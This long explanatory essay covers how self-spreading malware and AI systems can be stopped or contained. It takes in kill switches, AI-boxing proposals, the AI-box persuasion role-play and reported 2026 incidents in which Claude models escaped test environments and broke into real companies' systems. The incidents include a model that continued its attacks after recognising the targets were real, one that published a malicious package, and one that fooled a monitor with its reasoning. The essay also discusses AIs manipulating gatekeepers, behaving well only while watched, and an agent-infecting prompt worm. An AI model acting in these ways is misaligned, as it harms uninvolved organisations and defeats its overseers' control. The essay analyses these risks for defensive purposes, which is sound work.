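Even a careful clean-up may then fail. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each copy, independently of the others. With 20 copies, about as many as the Toronto worm made in an average run, the chance that at least one survives is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 1,000 copies, they should expect to miss about ten. A single survivor can be enough to restart the spread, as the Toronto researchers found when they overlooked one copy.

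Whether the system can be stopped depends on where the model runs, not on what its licence allows. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on one rented server, the police can seize the server or the hosting company can switch it off. A developer whose own agent misbehaves can shut down the servers it runs on without having to get a message through to the agent. But if the weights have been copied elsewhere, the developer may have running copies it can't reach, much as Stuxnet's operators did.

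The systems differ most in what they do when nobody answers:

| System | When contact is lost | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Attacks the machine | A server inside the network that answers in place of the real address |
| Stuxnet, later versions | Continues | The end date, for spread; engineers reloading clean software, for the controllers |
| Autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive | May continue within its limits | The limits on time, area and other conditions |
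| Agent calling a provider's model | Can't plan further steps | The provider, for the planning; somebody has to remove programs already installed |
| Agent with a local model | Continues | Finding each copy; a built-in stop, if it has one and keeps it |

### How much a stop is worth

For ordinary crime, though, defenders seem to lose little by cutting off an attacker's ability to stop the system, because the attacker's own wish to stop is a poor safeguard. A researcher stopped WannaCry, and the FBI deleted PlugX from thousands of American computers, without waiting for the operators to change their minds. Closing a channel also ends the theft and the new orders at once, which is usually worth more than a stop command that nobody has found yet. Defenders have good reason to keep a link open only when they know of a stop command and can use it.

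Losing the ability to stop the system matters more when the operator is a government or an AI developer. A government may want to end an operation because a crisis has passed or because the weapon is hitting the wrong people. A developer whose agent has gone wrong will almost certainly want to stop it. Both would do well to build in a way to stop the system that works without the link.

Such a stop works only if it remains in the system's code. During the first weekend, DShield, which tracks internet attacks, reported new variants of WannaCry with slight changes to the address that stopped the worm. By 17 May the NCSC's guidance listed two addresses. Defenders had to make each new address reachable, and if a version had lacked the check, there would have been no address for them to register.

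An AI agent might remove the stop without a person's help. The Toronto worm could alter its own code, and it twice arranged for a copy to restart after a shutdown. Such an agent could also rewrite an end date in its scaffold. The Toronto researchers did not report testing whether their worm would remove one, so this is only a reason for caution.

The means of stopping a system is harder to remove if the system needs something from outside to continue. An agent that runs on a hosted model has this dependence automatically, because it can't keep planning without the provider's answers. A designer could build the same dependence into other systems by making them shut down unless they regularly receive fresh permission. Cutting the link would then stop them, but an enemy could also disable them by jamming it. Drone makers are trying to remove this weakness, and an attacker who expects defenders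 to cut his channel has the same reason to avoid it.

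## What were proposals to box an AI meant to achieve?

Proposals to box an AI concern developers, who can decide what a system can affect before they switch it on. A defender who cuts a command-and-control channel, by contrast, is usually dealing with software that someone else has already built and released. Computer scientists already knew a simpler version of the boxing problem, in which the program is untrustworthy but not intelligent.

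### Running a program without letting it leak

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how someone can use a program he doesn't trust without the program passing on the data he gives it. Suppose a company calculates its payroll with another firm's software. The software needs access to the salaries, and it might send them to that firm. The company would notice an error in the payroll but might never find out about a leak.

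Lampson wanted a method that would work for any program. He accepted that some programs would no longer work properly under confinement, as long as none could leak information. He rejected the obvious rule, total isolation, which forbids a program to call any other program. He called it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can give information away.

A program can leave data in storage for someone else to read later. It can also hide data in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. Or it can use a *covert channel*, an effect that nobody designed to carry messages, such as the load the program puts on the computer.

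Lampson's main remedy was to let the customer determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and to have the operating system enforce those choices, if necessary by slowing the program down. He compared this to a purchase order, where the buyer states the price and the seller can refuse. Full enforcement may take a lot of resources, so a customer might only limit how much can leak. A bill in a fixed format might carry only ten bits, enough to distinguish 1,024 messages. That could reveal the director's approximate salary, but not the whole payroll.

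He admitted that nobody was likely to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His list contained the ones he had thought of. An incomplete list is a bigger weakness if the confined program can look for channels that the people confining it have missed.

### When the program is cleverer than its keepers

Lampson's untrusted program serves an owner outside, much as spyware serves its operator. The customer can safely read whatever the program produces, because the danger is that somebody else will read it too. Reading the output is no longer safe when the program is an AI that has its own goals and is cleverer than its users. Even if nobody outside is waiting for a message, the AI could do harm through the customer, who acts on what it tells him.

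Most boxing proposals concern *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that developers first create such systems inside a simulated world. The AI could do as it liked there while the developers watched, and they would give it access to the real world only if they judged it benign. Ideally the simulation would be leakproof, with nothing getting out.

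Chalmers conceded that this ideal is unattainable, since watching the simulation lets information out and a simulation that nobody watches is pointless. He also wanted to limit the information that gets in, because an AI that knew little about people would find it harder to influence them. Today's language models do not meet this condition, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed, but that a simulated world could give developers time to study earlier and weaker systems.

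Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol to come closer to Chalmers's ideal. The AI would answer only "safe questions", which people could have answered without it, and they would have to be willing to accept any of the permitted answers. In his example, scientists have two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. They have no reason to prefer either, so they ask the AI which to try first. The answer is a single bit, and either answer leads them to do something they might have done anyway.

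Such a small output can save years of work. If exactly one of the two cures works, the scientists would choose the wrong one first half the time, so a correct answer saves 18 months on average. With eight candidates, they would test an average of three and a half failures first, so a correct answer of only three bits would save ten and a half years. But the AI could not describe a cure that nobody had thought of, which is the kind of help people most want from a superintelligence. Yampolskiy hoped the protocol might delay the harm and let people benefit in the meantime.

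An *Oracle AI* has a much wider output. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It could explain the new cure, and people would decide whether to make it. The paper finds considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of AI, since someone who follows its advice is carrying out a plan they may not fully understand.

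In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) treated boxing as one of four methods of "capability control", which limit what an AI can do instead of trying to give it better goals. Boxing puts the system in "an environment in which it is unable to cause harm". The other three methods are giving the system incentives to cooperate, *stunting* it by restricting its abilities or information, and setting *tripwires* that detect dangerous behaviour and shut it down. Bostrom argued that developers must have some controls in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because it may be too late to add them afterwards.

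*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) aimed to turn these ideas into software that an ordinary research team could use. The same researchers' earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), argued that careful developers would test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) before using it. An AGI is an AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. The box is meant to make the testing reliable as well as safe, because an AGI with bad goals might falsify its test results, interfere with the monitoring or leave copies of itself in the hardware.

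The proposals allow very different outputs:

| Proposal | Confined system | Permitted outputs | Harm to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampson | Any untrusted program | Results, to the customer; a bill in a form the customer sets | The customer's data reaching the program's owner |
| Chalmers | An AI in a simulated world | Whatever the developers observe | The AI acting on the real world before they have judged it |
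| Yampolskiy | A superintelligence | Choices from a short list of acceptable answers | Manipulation and hidden messages |
| *Thinking inside the box* | An AI that only answers questions | Answers | The AI acting directly on flawed goals |
| *Superintelligence*, boxing | A superintelligence | As few as its usefulness allows | Any harm outside the box |
| Babcock and colleagues | An AGI under test | Depends on how dangerous the developers think it is | Escape, manipulation, and tampering with tests |

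### How a box differs from a cut

A box limits what a system can affect, whether or not anyone is directing it, while cutting a channel removes only the person who directs the system. The Toronto worm took no orders, so there was no channel to cut. The isolation of the test network kept it off the internet.

Cutting a channel is meant to shut the operator out, but in a boxing proposal the operator is the developer, who keeps one of the few open links and can still turn the system off. Brian Clegg, a reviewer quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, thought the book gave too little attention to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. His point holds as long as every copy of the system is inside the box.

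Someone also has to choose to box the system before it does any harm. A criminal who releases a worm will not box it first. The victim can isolate infected machines afterwards, but only those he knows about and controls.

A box also does not protect what is inside it. Once Stuxnet was on the same side of the air gap as the centrifuges at Natanz, it could damage them without anything crossing the gap again. Babcock and colleagues expect that developers will be able to disconnect an AGI from the internet while they test it, but they say this does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. They want barriers inside the box as well, so that the AI can't reach the equipment used to monitor it.

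### The people who read the output

Even if the hardware is secure, somebody has to read the AI's output. Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, wrote a short dialogue in which one person suggests sealing an AI in hardware with a single communication line to its programmers. The other replies that this might contain an AI less clever than a human, but that a cleverer one would persuade someone to let it out, because "humans are not secure".

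To test this, Yudkowsky devised a role-play. One player is the AI and the other is the gatekeeper, who has decided not to let it out. They type messages to each other for at least two hours. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it, so tricking him into typing the words or bribing him with real money does not count. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, promising to pay the gatekeeper $10 the first time and $20 the second if the AI lost. *AI-Box Experiment*, a short web article on the role-play, reports that the AI's side won three of five tests in total.

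The published evidence is very thin, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules forbid both players from revealing anything except the outcome, unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that people who read the winning argument would persuade themselves that it would not have worked on them. That may be true, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in.

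Other players report wins for both sides. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a win for the AI. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI's player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

Five tests are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often gatekeepers give in. Even if the players had been chosen at random, three releases in five would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky's stated policy was instead to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, which makes a win more impressive. In the two games of 2002, though, the gatekeeper lost only the promised $10 or $20 by letting him out.

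The rules also make the gatekeeper's job harder than it needs to be. He has to keep talking, and he can't consult a friend. If he asks for a week to think, the other player can declare that the week has passed. A commenter on the frustrated player's report would want to sleep on a real AI's arguments and discuss them with other people. A laboratory could insist on that, and could require several people to agree before anyone changed the AI's access. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers as a possible extension.

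If the reports are honest, the role-plays show that a person determined to refuse can still be talked into letting the AI out. They don't show how trained staff would do under better rules. But the games that the gatekeepers won offer little reassurance, because a human played the AI in every game and a superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive.

Babcock and colleagues note that only a handful of people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Those people would still be exposed to any manipulation the AI was capable of, and one of them might release it deliberately for ideological reasons. Staff might also switch off a tripwire that keeps raising what look like false alarms.

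### Whether a safe box would be any use

Yampolskiy's safe questions largely avoid the problem of persuasion, since an AI that can only pick from a short list of answers can't argue with anyone, but it also can't explain its answers. If it gave good answers for a year, its keepers would be tempted to ask for its reasons, and each time they loosened the restriction, the AI would have more room to influence them.

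Babcock and colleagues sort boxes by their cost to the developer. *Light* containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. It may hold a weak system that proves more capable than its developers expected, but probably not a superintelligence. *Medium* containment might add specialised hardware, or stop the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs. The cost is higher but stays within the same order of magnitude. *Heavy* containment is for a system that might find any weakness that exists. It could mean limiting the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, or housing it in a data centre in a very inaccessible place.

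Competing developers seem unlikely to accept heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind. The strictest boxes are therefore unlikely to exist when they are most needed, unless governments require them or the competitors agree on them.

Even a perfect box would not stop other developers from building an unconfined system. *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better. The guide adds that this comparison may be too pessimistic, since a confined AI might be nearly as useful as an unconfined one, or at least help bring about a more stable situation.

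Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it to test systems that developers are also trying to make safe in other ways, such as by teaching them what people value or building them to accept correction. On this view, a box can be worth having even if it makes the AI almost useless, because nobody needs to rely on a system that is still being tested.

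The test results may mislead, though, because a system with the goal of escaping would have good reason to behave well while people were watching. Bostrom therefore thinks developers can't rely on observing behaviour. Developers could try to keep the system ignorant of the tests, but they also want to teach it what people value. That means telling it about people, and the same knowledge would help it manipulate them.

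### What the undecidability result proves

If developers could calculate beforehand whether an AI would do harm, they could release the safe ones and keep the rest boxed. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove that no general method of doing this exists. They start from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can solve the *halting problem*, which means correctly determining in finite time, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

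The argument shows that a perfect harm-checker would do what Turing proved impossible:

1. Suppose that a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*) always says correctly whether program *R* will harm people when it runs on input *D*.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever stops, goes on to do something harmful.
3. *T* runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone by itself, so the new program does harm if and only if *T* stops.
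4. Checking the new program with Harm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops.
5. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so it would solve the halting problem. Harm therefore can't exist.

The theorem is correct, but the paper's title goes well beyond it. The proof shows that no single procedure can determine for every program whether it is harmless, but some particular programs can still be shown to be harmless, just as anyone can see that a program that prints one word and then quits will stop.

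Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof that any of them is safe, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Engineers can prove properties of restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but a superintelligence would take in information about the whole world and could run any program.

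The paper supports this with the example of "busy beavers", very simple programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When it was written, nobody had proved which program with five internal states wrote the most. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved it in 2024. People can therefore solve a particular case of a problem that has no general solution, but this case took decades even though the program is tiny. Predicting everything a superintelligence might do looks hopeless by comparison.

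A box does not have to depend on such predictions, however. In the paper, a system counts as containable only if its keepers can block it whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Keepers who are willing to block some harmless actions can use a much weaker checker, one that approves an action only when it can prove that the action is safe. The theorem implies that such a checker will sometimes refuse a harmless action, but not that it must ever approve a harmful one.

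The third step of the proof assumes that isolation works, so that *T* can't affect the outside world. The theorem is about deciding what to let out of a box, and it doesn't establish whether the box will contain the system.

Lampson described confinement as a constraint that somebody imposes on a program when it runs, not as a property of the program. Keepers who let an AI answer only yes or no don't have to predict its answer, but they must be sure that they can accept the consequences of either and that nothing else gets out.

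The second condition is a hard engineering problem. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found critical ones, discovered within the previous two years, in every major isolation product they looked at. They recommend putting several dissimilar barriers around the AI, so that a single flaw is not enough to let it out. If each of three barriers had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand. But an AI that is good enough at finding flaws to get through one barrier is more likely to get through the others, so the actual chance would be higher.

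## How well has isolation held in recent tests of AI models?

Developers now isolate their models mainly to test them. Before releasing a model, they test how well it can break into computers, often with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to get into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. Most of these exercises run on a closed network so that the model attacks only simulated targets.

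On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests for similar incidents.

### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the model entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents and three victims.

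All six runs took place in environments owned by Irregular, an outside security company. The model was told that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But it did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither company noticed. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before the review. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either.

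Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who ran another 23,500 tests would have a 63% chance of at least one intrusion if the runs were independent, but one mistake in setting up an exercise affects every run of it. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular test, which is close to zero if the network is closed and may be high if it is open.

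In a test of Claude Mythos 5, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access, which was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. That is nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. The comparison is loose because the institute's figure covers a single model and counts a wider range of actions. Still, it suggests that the review's rate was low mostly because most of the networks were closed, not because the models held back.

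A low failure rate is reassuring only if each failure does little harm and the harm can be repaired. In one of the six runs, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry of ready-made code. The registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One belonged to a security company uninvolved in the exercise, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems.

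The runs that led to intrusions each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anyone watching would have had time to stop them, but Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and did so after the tests.

### The second search

In August, Anthropic found a set of records that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the total to seven runs, all in environments built by the same partner.

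Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

This is fairly good evidence that no similar case remains in those records, but a model reviewing records can treat false statements in them as true. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

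The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that hardly any other developer could run a search this large, and that Anthropic still did not find a January intrusion until August. Rules requiring companies to report such incidents apply only once the company knows about them.

### What the models did when the targets looked real

Anthropic found no run in which a model set out to escape. The models were looking for the hidden data, as instructed, and went through a connection that happened to be open. In two of the three incidents disclosed in July, the model had trouble reaching its fictional target and turned to real systems it could reach.

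The three models responded differently to growing evidence that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued. The company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

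In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models' dispositions.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement on 9 September, after its researchers restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop looked like luck, since it kept attacking in most of the repeats. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

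Anthropic now blames the incidents on both the open connection and two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to do harm to finish a task. The Next Web instead describes the incidents as a problem with the supply of test environments "rather than four independent model failures".

On isolation, The Next Web has the stronger argument. Anthropic itself believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the networks had been closed as intended. That is easy to accept, because the models used an open connection and did not have to break anything to get out. Better-behaved models would have reduced the damage, but not reliably. In a simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that the simulation may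 not predict behaviour on real networks, but 30% is much too high to rely on a model's restraint instead of a closed network.

### Declared and checked isolation

Isolation is *declared* when somebody states in a contract, a settings file or the instructions to the model that a system has no connection to the outside. It is *checked* when somebody has tried the connections from inside and confirmed that they fail. In the four incidents, the environments' isolation had been declared but not checked. Anthropic concedes that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

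In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Nine years earlier, Babcock and colleagues had advised against relying on one barrier. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before each evaluation. Before a series of runs, the organisation should also tell the model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Humans should closely supervise this test, which should ideally run inside a second isolated environment.

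Testers should also make sure that each exercise has a solution. This matters for containment because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another way to finish.

Anthropic also wants testers to change the wording of their instructions from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". If the old wording is false, it gives the model a reason to treat every real system it finds as part of the simulation. The new wording still applies when somebody has left a connection open by mistake. It works only if the model obeys, though, so it can back up a closed network but can't replace one.

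Irregular's test environments were not the only ones with configuration mistakes. When Anthropic ran automated monitors over the records of its recent internal tests, it found that models had made use of various mistakes people had made in setting up the environments. None of these had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Where Anthropic had used its own isolation software, no model had broken through it to reach something outside, as far as the monitors could tell.

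A check covers only the escape routes that somebody thought to try, so it may miss unknown flaws, and a later change to the settings can invalidate its result. Anthropic has therefore added live monitors that block any action that looks like an attempt to get out, end the task and alert a person. The company reports that these monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. That is encouraging, but incidents it has already studied are easier to catch than new ones.

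### How the Toronto team contained its worm

Guan and colleagues built their worm to spread, so they had more reason than most to worry about isolation. They put the network controls in the *hypervisor*, the software that creates and runs the virtual machines.

The location of the controls matters because the worm took over most of the machines in an average run. An intruder with administrator's rights on a machine can usually switch off that machine's own firewall. The worm would have had to break out of the virtual machine to change rules that the hypervisor enforces, which is much harder than any task the researchers had set it.

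The team also used launch attestation, which generally means confirming that a system has started in its approved state before letting it run. Of the measures described here, this comes closest to making the check an automatic part of the test. The worm had features to limit its spread. Only the research team could access the code and experimental data, and the researchers asked university officials to help protect the equipment from outsiders who might have wanted to steal the worm.

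Guan and colleagues describe the evaluation as safe and report no escape. It was an easier test of isolation than Anthropic's because the worm had plenty of vulnerable machines and saved downloads within reach, and so had little need to get out. A stronger model with an impossible task would be a much harder test of the same controls. The team plans to publish its containment practices and test environment, which would let other researchers run that test.

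### Removing internet access

Some tests need the internet or are less realistic without it. Testers can allow only certain connections, but Claude has not always kept to such limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude got round limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages, or reached data that websites restricted to paying or authorised users. Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

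*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The AI Security Institute has also stopped allowing it by default. These decisions make mistakes easier to recognise. If no test should have a connection, any outside traffic is a fault, and testers don't have to work out which requests were legitimate. However, developers also learn less about how a model behaves on the real internet, where many of its users will send it.

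### What outsiders have been able to confirm

Almost everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has already corrected both their number and its explanation of what caused them. The corrections made the company look worse, which counts in favour of its honesty, but they also show how unreliable a first account can be.

In September Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR was to have wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, which could be extended. By early December it had apparently not published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, examines Anthropic's own risk report instead. The reviewers worked only from that report, and Anthropic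 could veto publication. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a closer arrangement announced that month, which should make later reviews more informative.

METR (2026) also reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outside organisations. Other evaluators could usefully check their tests too, since Anthropic found its incidents only after looking for them.

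None of these tests involved an air gap, so the best evidence about air gaps still comes from Stuxnet. Even Anthropic's rules for a sealed test allow one outside connection, to the model itself, because Claude runs on remote servers. The Toronto team's boundary was a set of software controls around a virtual network. To test an air gap, somebody would have to run both the model and the exercise on hardware with no outside connection. An outside tester could do that with an open-weight model, but not with a model whose developer keeps the weights.

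## What does containment still buy against a system that plans for itself?

Even when a boundary holds, the system can still act on everything inside it. How much harm it can do there depends on the system and on which connections the defender cuts. The table below assumes that each cut works, that the agent's model is already running inside the network, and that the developer owns the hardware in the box. A boxed AI has no command server to block, so it has two rows instead of three.

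| System | What the defender cuts | Theft | Sabotage inside the boundary | Further spread | Adaptation to surprises | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | One command server | Reports go to the other server | Continues | Continues | Operators can send a new version | Poor: an update might prevent new sabotage |
| Stuxnet | All outbound traffic | Stops, unless someone carries data out | Continues | Continues by local network and USB stick | Only if someone carries in a new version | Poor: an update carried in by hand |
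| Stuxnet | Every connection between machines | Stops, unless someone carries data out | Continues on infected controllers | Only by USB stick | Only if someone carries in a new version | Poor: an update carried to each machine |
| Agent with a local model | One command server | Continues if there is another way out | Continues | Continues | Continues | Only through another channel |
| Agent with a local model | All outbound traffic | Stops | Continues | Continues inside the network | Continues, without outside information | None, unless it has a built-in stop |
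| Agent with a local model | Every connection between machines | Stops | Continues on machines it holds | Stops | Only on machines that run the model | None, unless it has a built-in stop |
| Boxed AI | Everything except the permitted outputs | Only what fits through the outputs | Possible | Stops at the box | Continues, with what its keepers let in | Good: the developer can switch it off |
| Boxed AI | Every connection | Stops | Possible | Stops | Continues, with what is in the box | Good, by hand |

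Sabotage hardly changes from row to row, because none of the cuts separates the system from the things next to it. Stuxnet and the agent differ most in adaptation, because only the agent can make a new plan after the cut.

An AI is much easier to stop while it is contained. OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. For other problems, someone has to notice before the job can be stopped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That is about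 50 times as long as the stop takes, so faster detection would now help more than a faster shutdown.

### What the boundary limits

Containment mainly limits what a system can reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an experiment that compared this with telling agents to be careful. Researchers wrote a message called AgentWorm that got AI agents to save harmful instructions in their own settings and pass them on to other agents. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The most specific written warning reduced its success rate from 65% to 37%. Running the agents in temporary sandboxes, enclosed workspaces from which they could not change their permanent settings, reduced complete infections to zero. However, the agents were not looking for flaws in the sandbox, so the result is little evidence of how well one would contain a model that was looking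 for them.

A boundary can also give defenders time. Guan and colleagues advise defenders to compare how long a worm takes to spread with how long it takes to check and install a patch. The researchers' worm took about five days to reach half the test network, which is enough time to patch many machines if somebody has noticed the worm. They expect this window to shrink as hardware and models improve.

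An agent without an outside connection also can't look up flaws that become public after the cut. This protects less against a model that can find flaws for itself. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. But hosted models like Astra are reached over the internet, so an agent whose outbound traffic is all blocked can use only whatever weaker model fits on the machines inside. Blocking therefore helps most while hosted models are much more capable than local ones.

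### What shares the enclosure

A hospital that isolates its network while an agent is inside protects other hospitals. The agent can still reach the hospital's own patient records and any backups on the same network.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* considers an agent confined to a sandbox with no outside connection, whose owner has saved a copy of its contents. The agent could still destroy the contents, and they would be gone until someone restored them. Developers testing a model can accept this because the sandbox is disposable. A hospital network is not disposable, so the hospital needs a backup that nothing inside the containment boundary can alter. According to the paper, such a backup could keep the damage from becoming permanent or widespread, though it would not undo the first deletion.

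Cutting the connection can even trigger damage. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that researchers identified in November 2025, spread through packages of ready-made code and needed no central command server. It compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. According to their analysis, the worm was designed to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. Nobody has shown how often it did so, but a defender who blocked its connections and left it running might have set off the deletion. It is therefore safer to stop the program, or the whole machine, at the same time as cutting it off.

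### A simple model of spread

Suppose each copy of a worm can reach *k* other machines and takes over a share *p* of them before defenders remove it. Each copy then produces *k* × *p* new copies on average. If that number is above one, the outbreak grows, and if it is below one, each generation is smaller than the last until the outbreak dies out.

In an invented example, each copy can reach 30 machines and infects 10% of them, so it produces three more copies. After four generations, one infected machine has become 121 (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). If segmentation reduces the number of reachable machines to six, each copy produces an average of 0.6 more, and the outbreak averages 2.5 machines, including the first (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6)).

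| Defence (invented figures) | *k* | *p* | *k* × *p* | Average size of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10% | 3.0 | 121 machines after four generations, and growing |
| Patching | 30 | 5% | 1.5 | 13 machines after four generations, and growing |
| Segmentation | 6 | 10% | 0.6 | 2.5 machines in total |
| Both | 6 | 5% | 0.3 | 1.4 machines in total |

In the model, disconnecting machines earlier also leaves fewer of them infected. The Toronto worm averaged about five generations in seven days, or one every day and a half. At that pace, without patching or segmentation, about 13 machines would be infected if the defender disconnected every machine after three days, and about 121 if the defender waited six days.

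Containing the worm through segmentation alone would be hard on a network as weak as the Toronto one. Clark estimated that a single attempt by the worm succeeded 37% of the time. If each copy could reach three machines and tried each once, it would produce 1.11 more copies on average, so the outbreak would grow. To prevent that, the defender would have to let each machine reach no more than two others. Few companies could work like that, so most would also have to fix many of the weaknesses.

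Repeated attempts make containment harder. In the example with six reachable machines, a second independent attempt on each raises the worm's chance of infecting it from 10% to 19%. Each copy then produces 1.14 more on average, so an outbreak that would have died out grows. Removing infected machines before they can try again is therefore as important as limiting what they can reach.

That calculation assumes that each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success on every machine. If instead one machine in ten has a weakness the worm can use and the rest have none, retrying doesn't help. In the Toronto network, the worm compromised some machines every time and others almost never, so a real network probably falls somewhere between these two cases.

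The model also assumes that each copy finds new machines to attack. Copies in the same segment share the same targets, so the worm can infect at most seven machines in a sealed segment of seven, however often it tries. But one backup server that connects to every segment could spread the worm to all of them, even if the average machine can reach very few others.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* shows how an average can mislead, using invented infection rates for two groups of AI agents, one well connected and one more isolated. An infected agent in the well-connected group infects 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. An infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the well-connected group. The outbreak would die out within either group alone.

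The two groups together keep the outbreak going. One infected agent in the well-connected group leads to four infections there, counting itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.75)). Those four infect 1.6 agents in the isolated group, and spread within that group raises the total there to about 2.9. Those 2.9 then infect 1.6 new agents in the well-connected group, more than the one that started the cycle. Overall, the outbreak grows by about 9% a generation.

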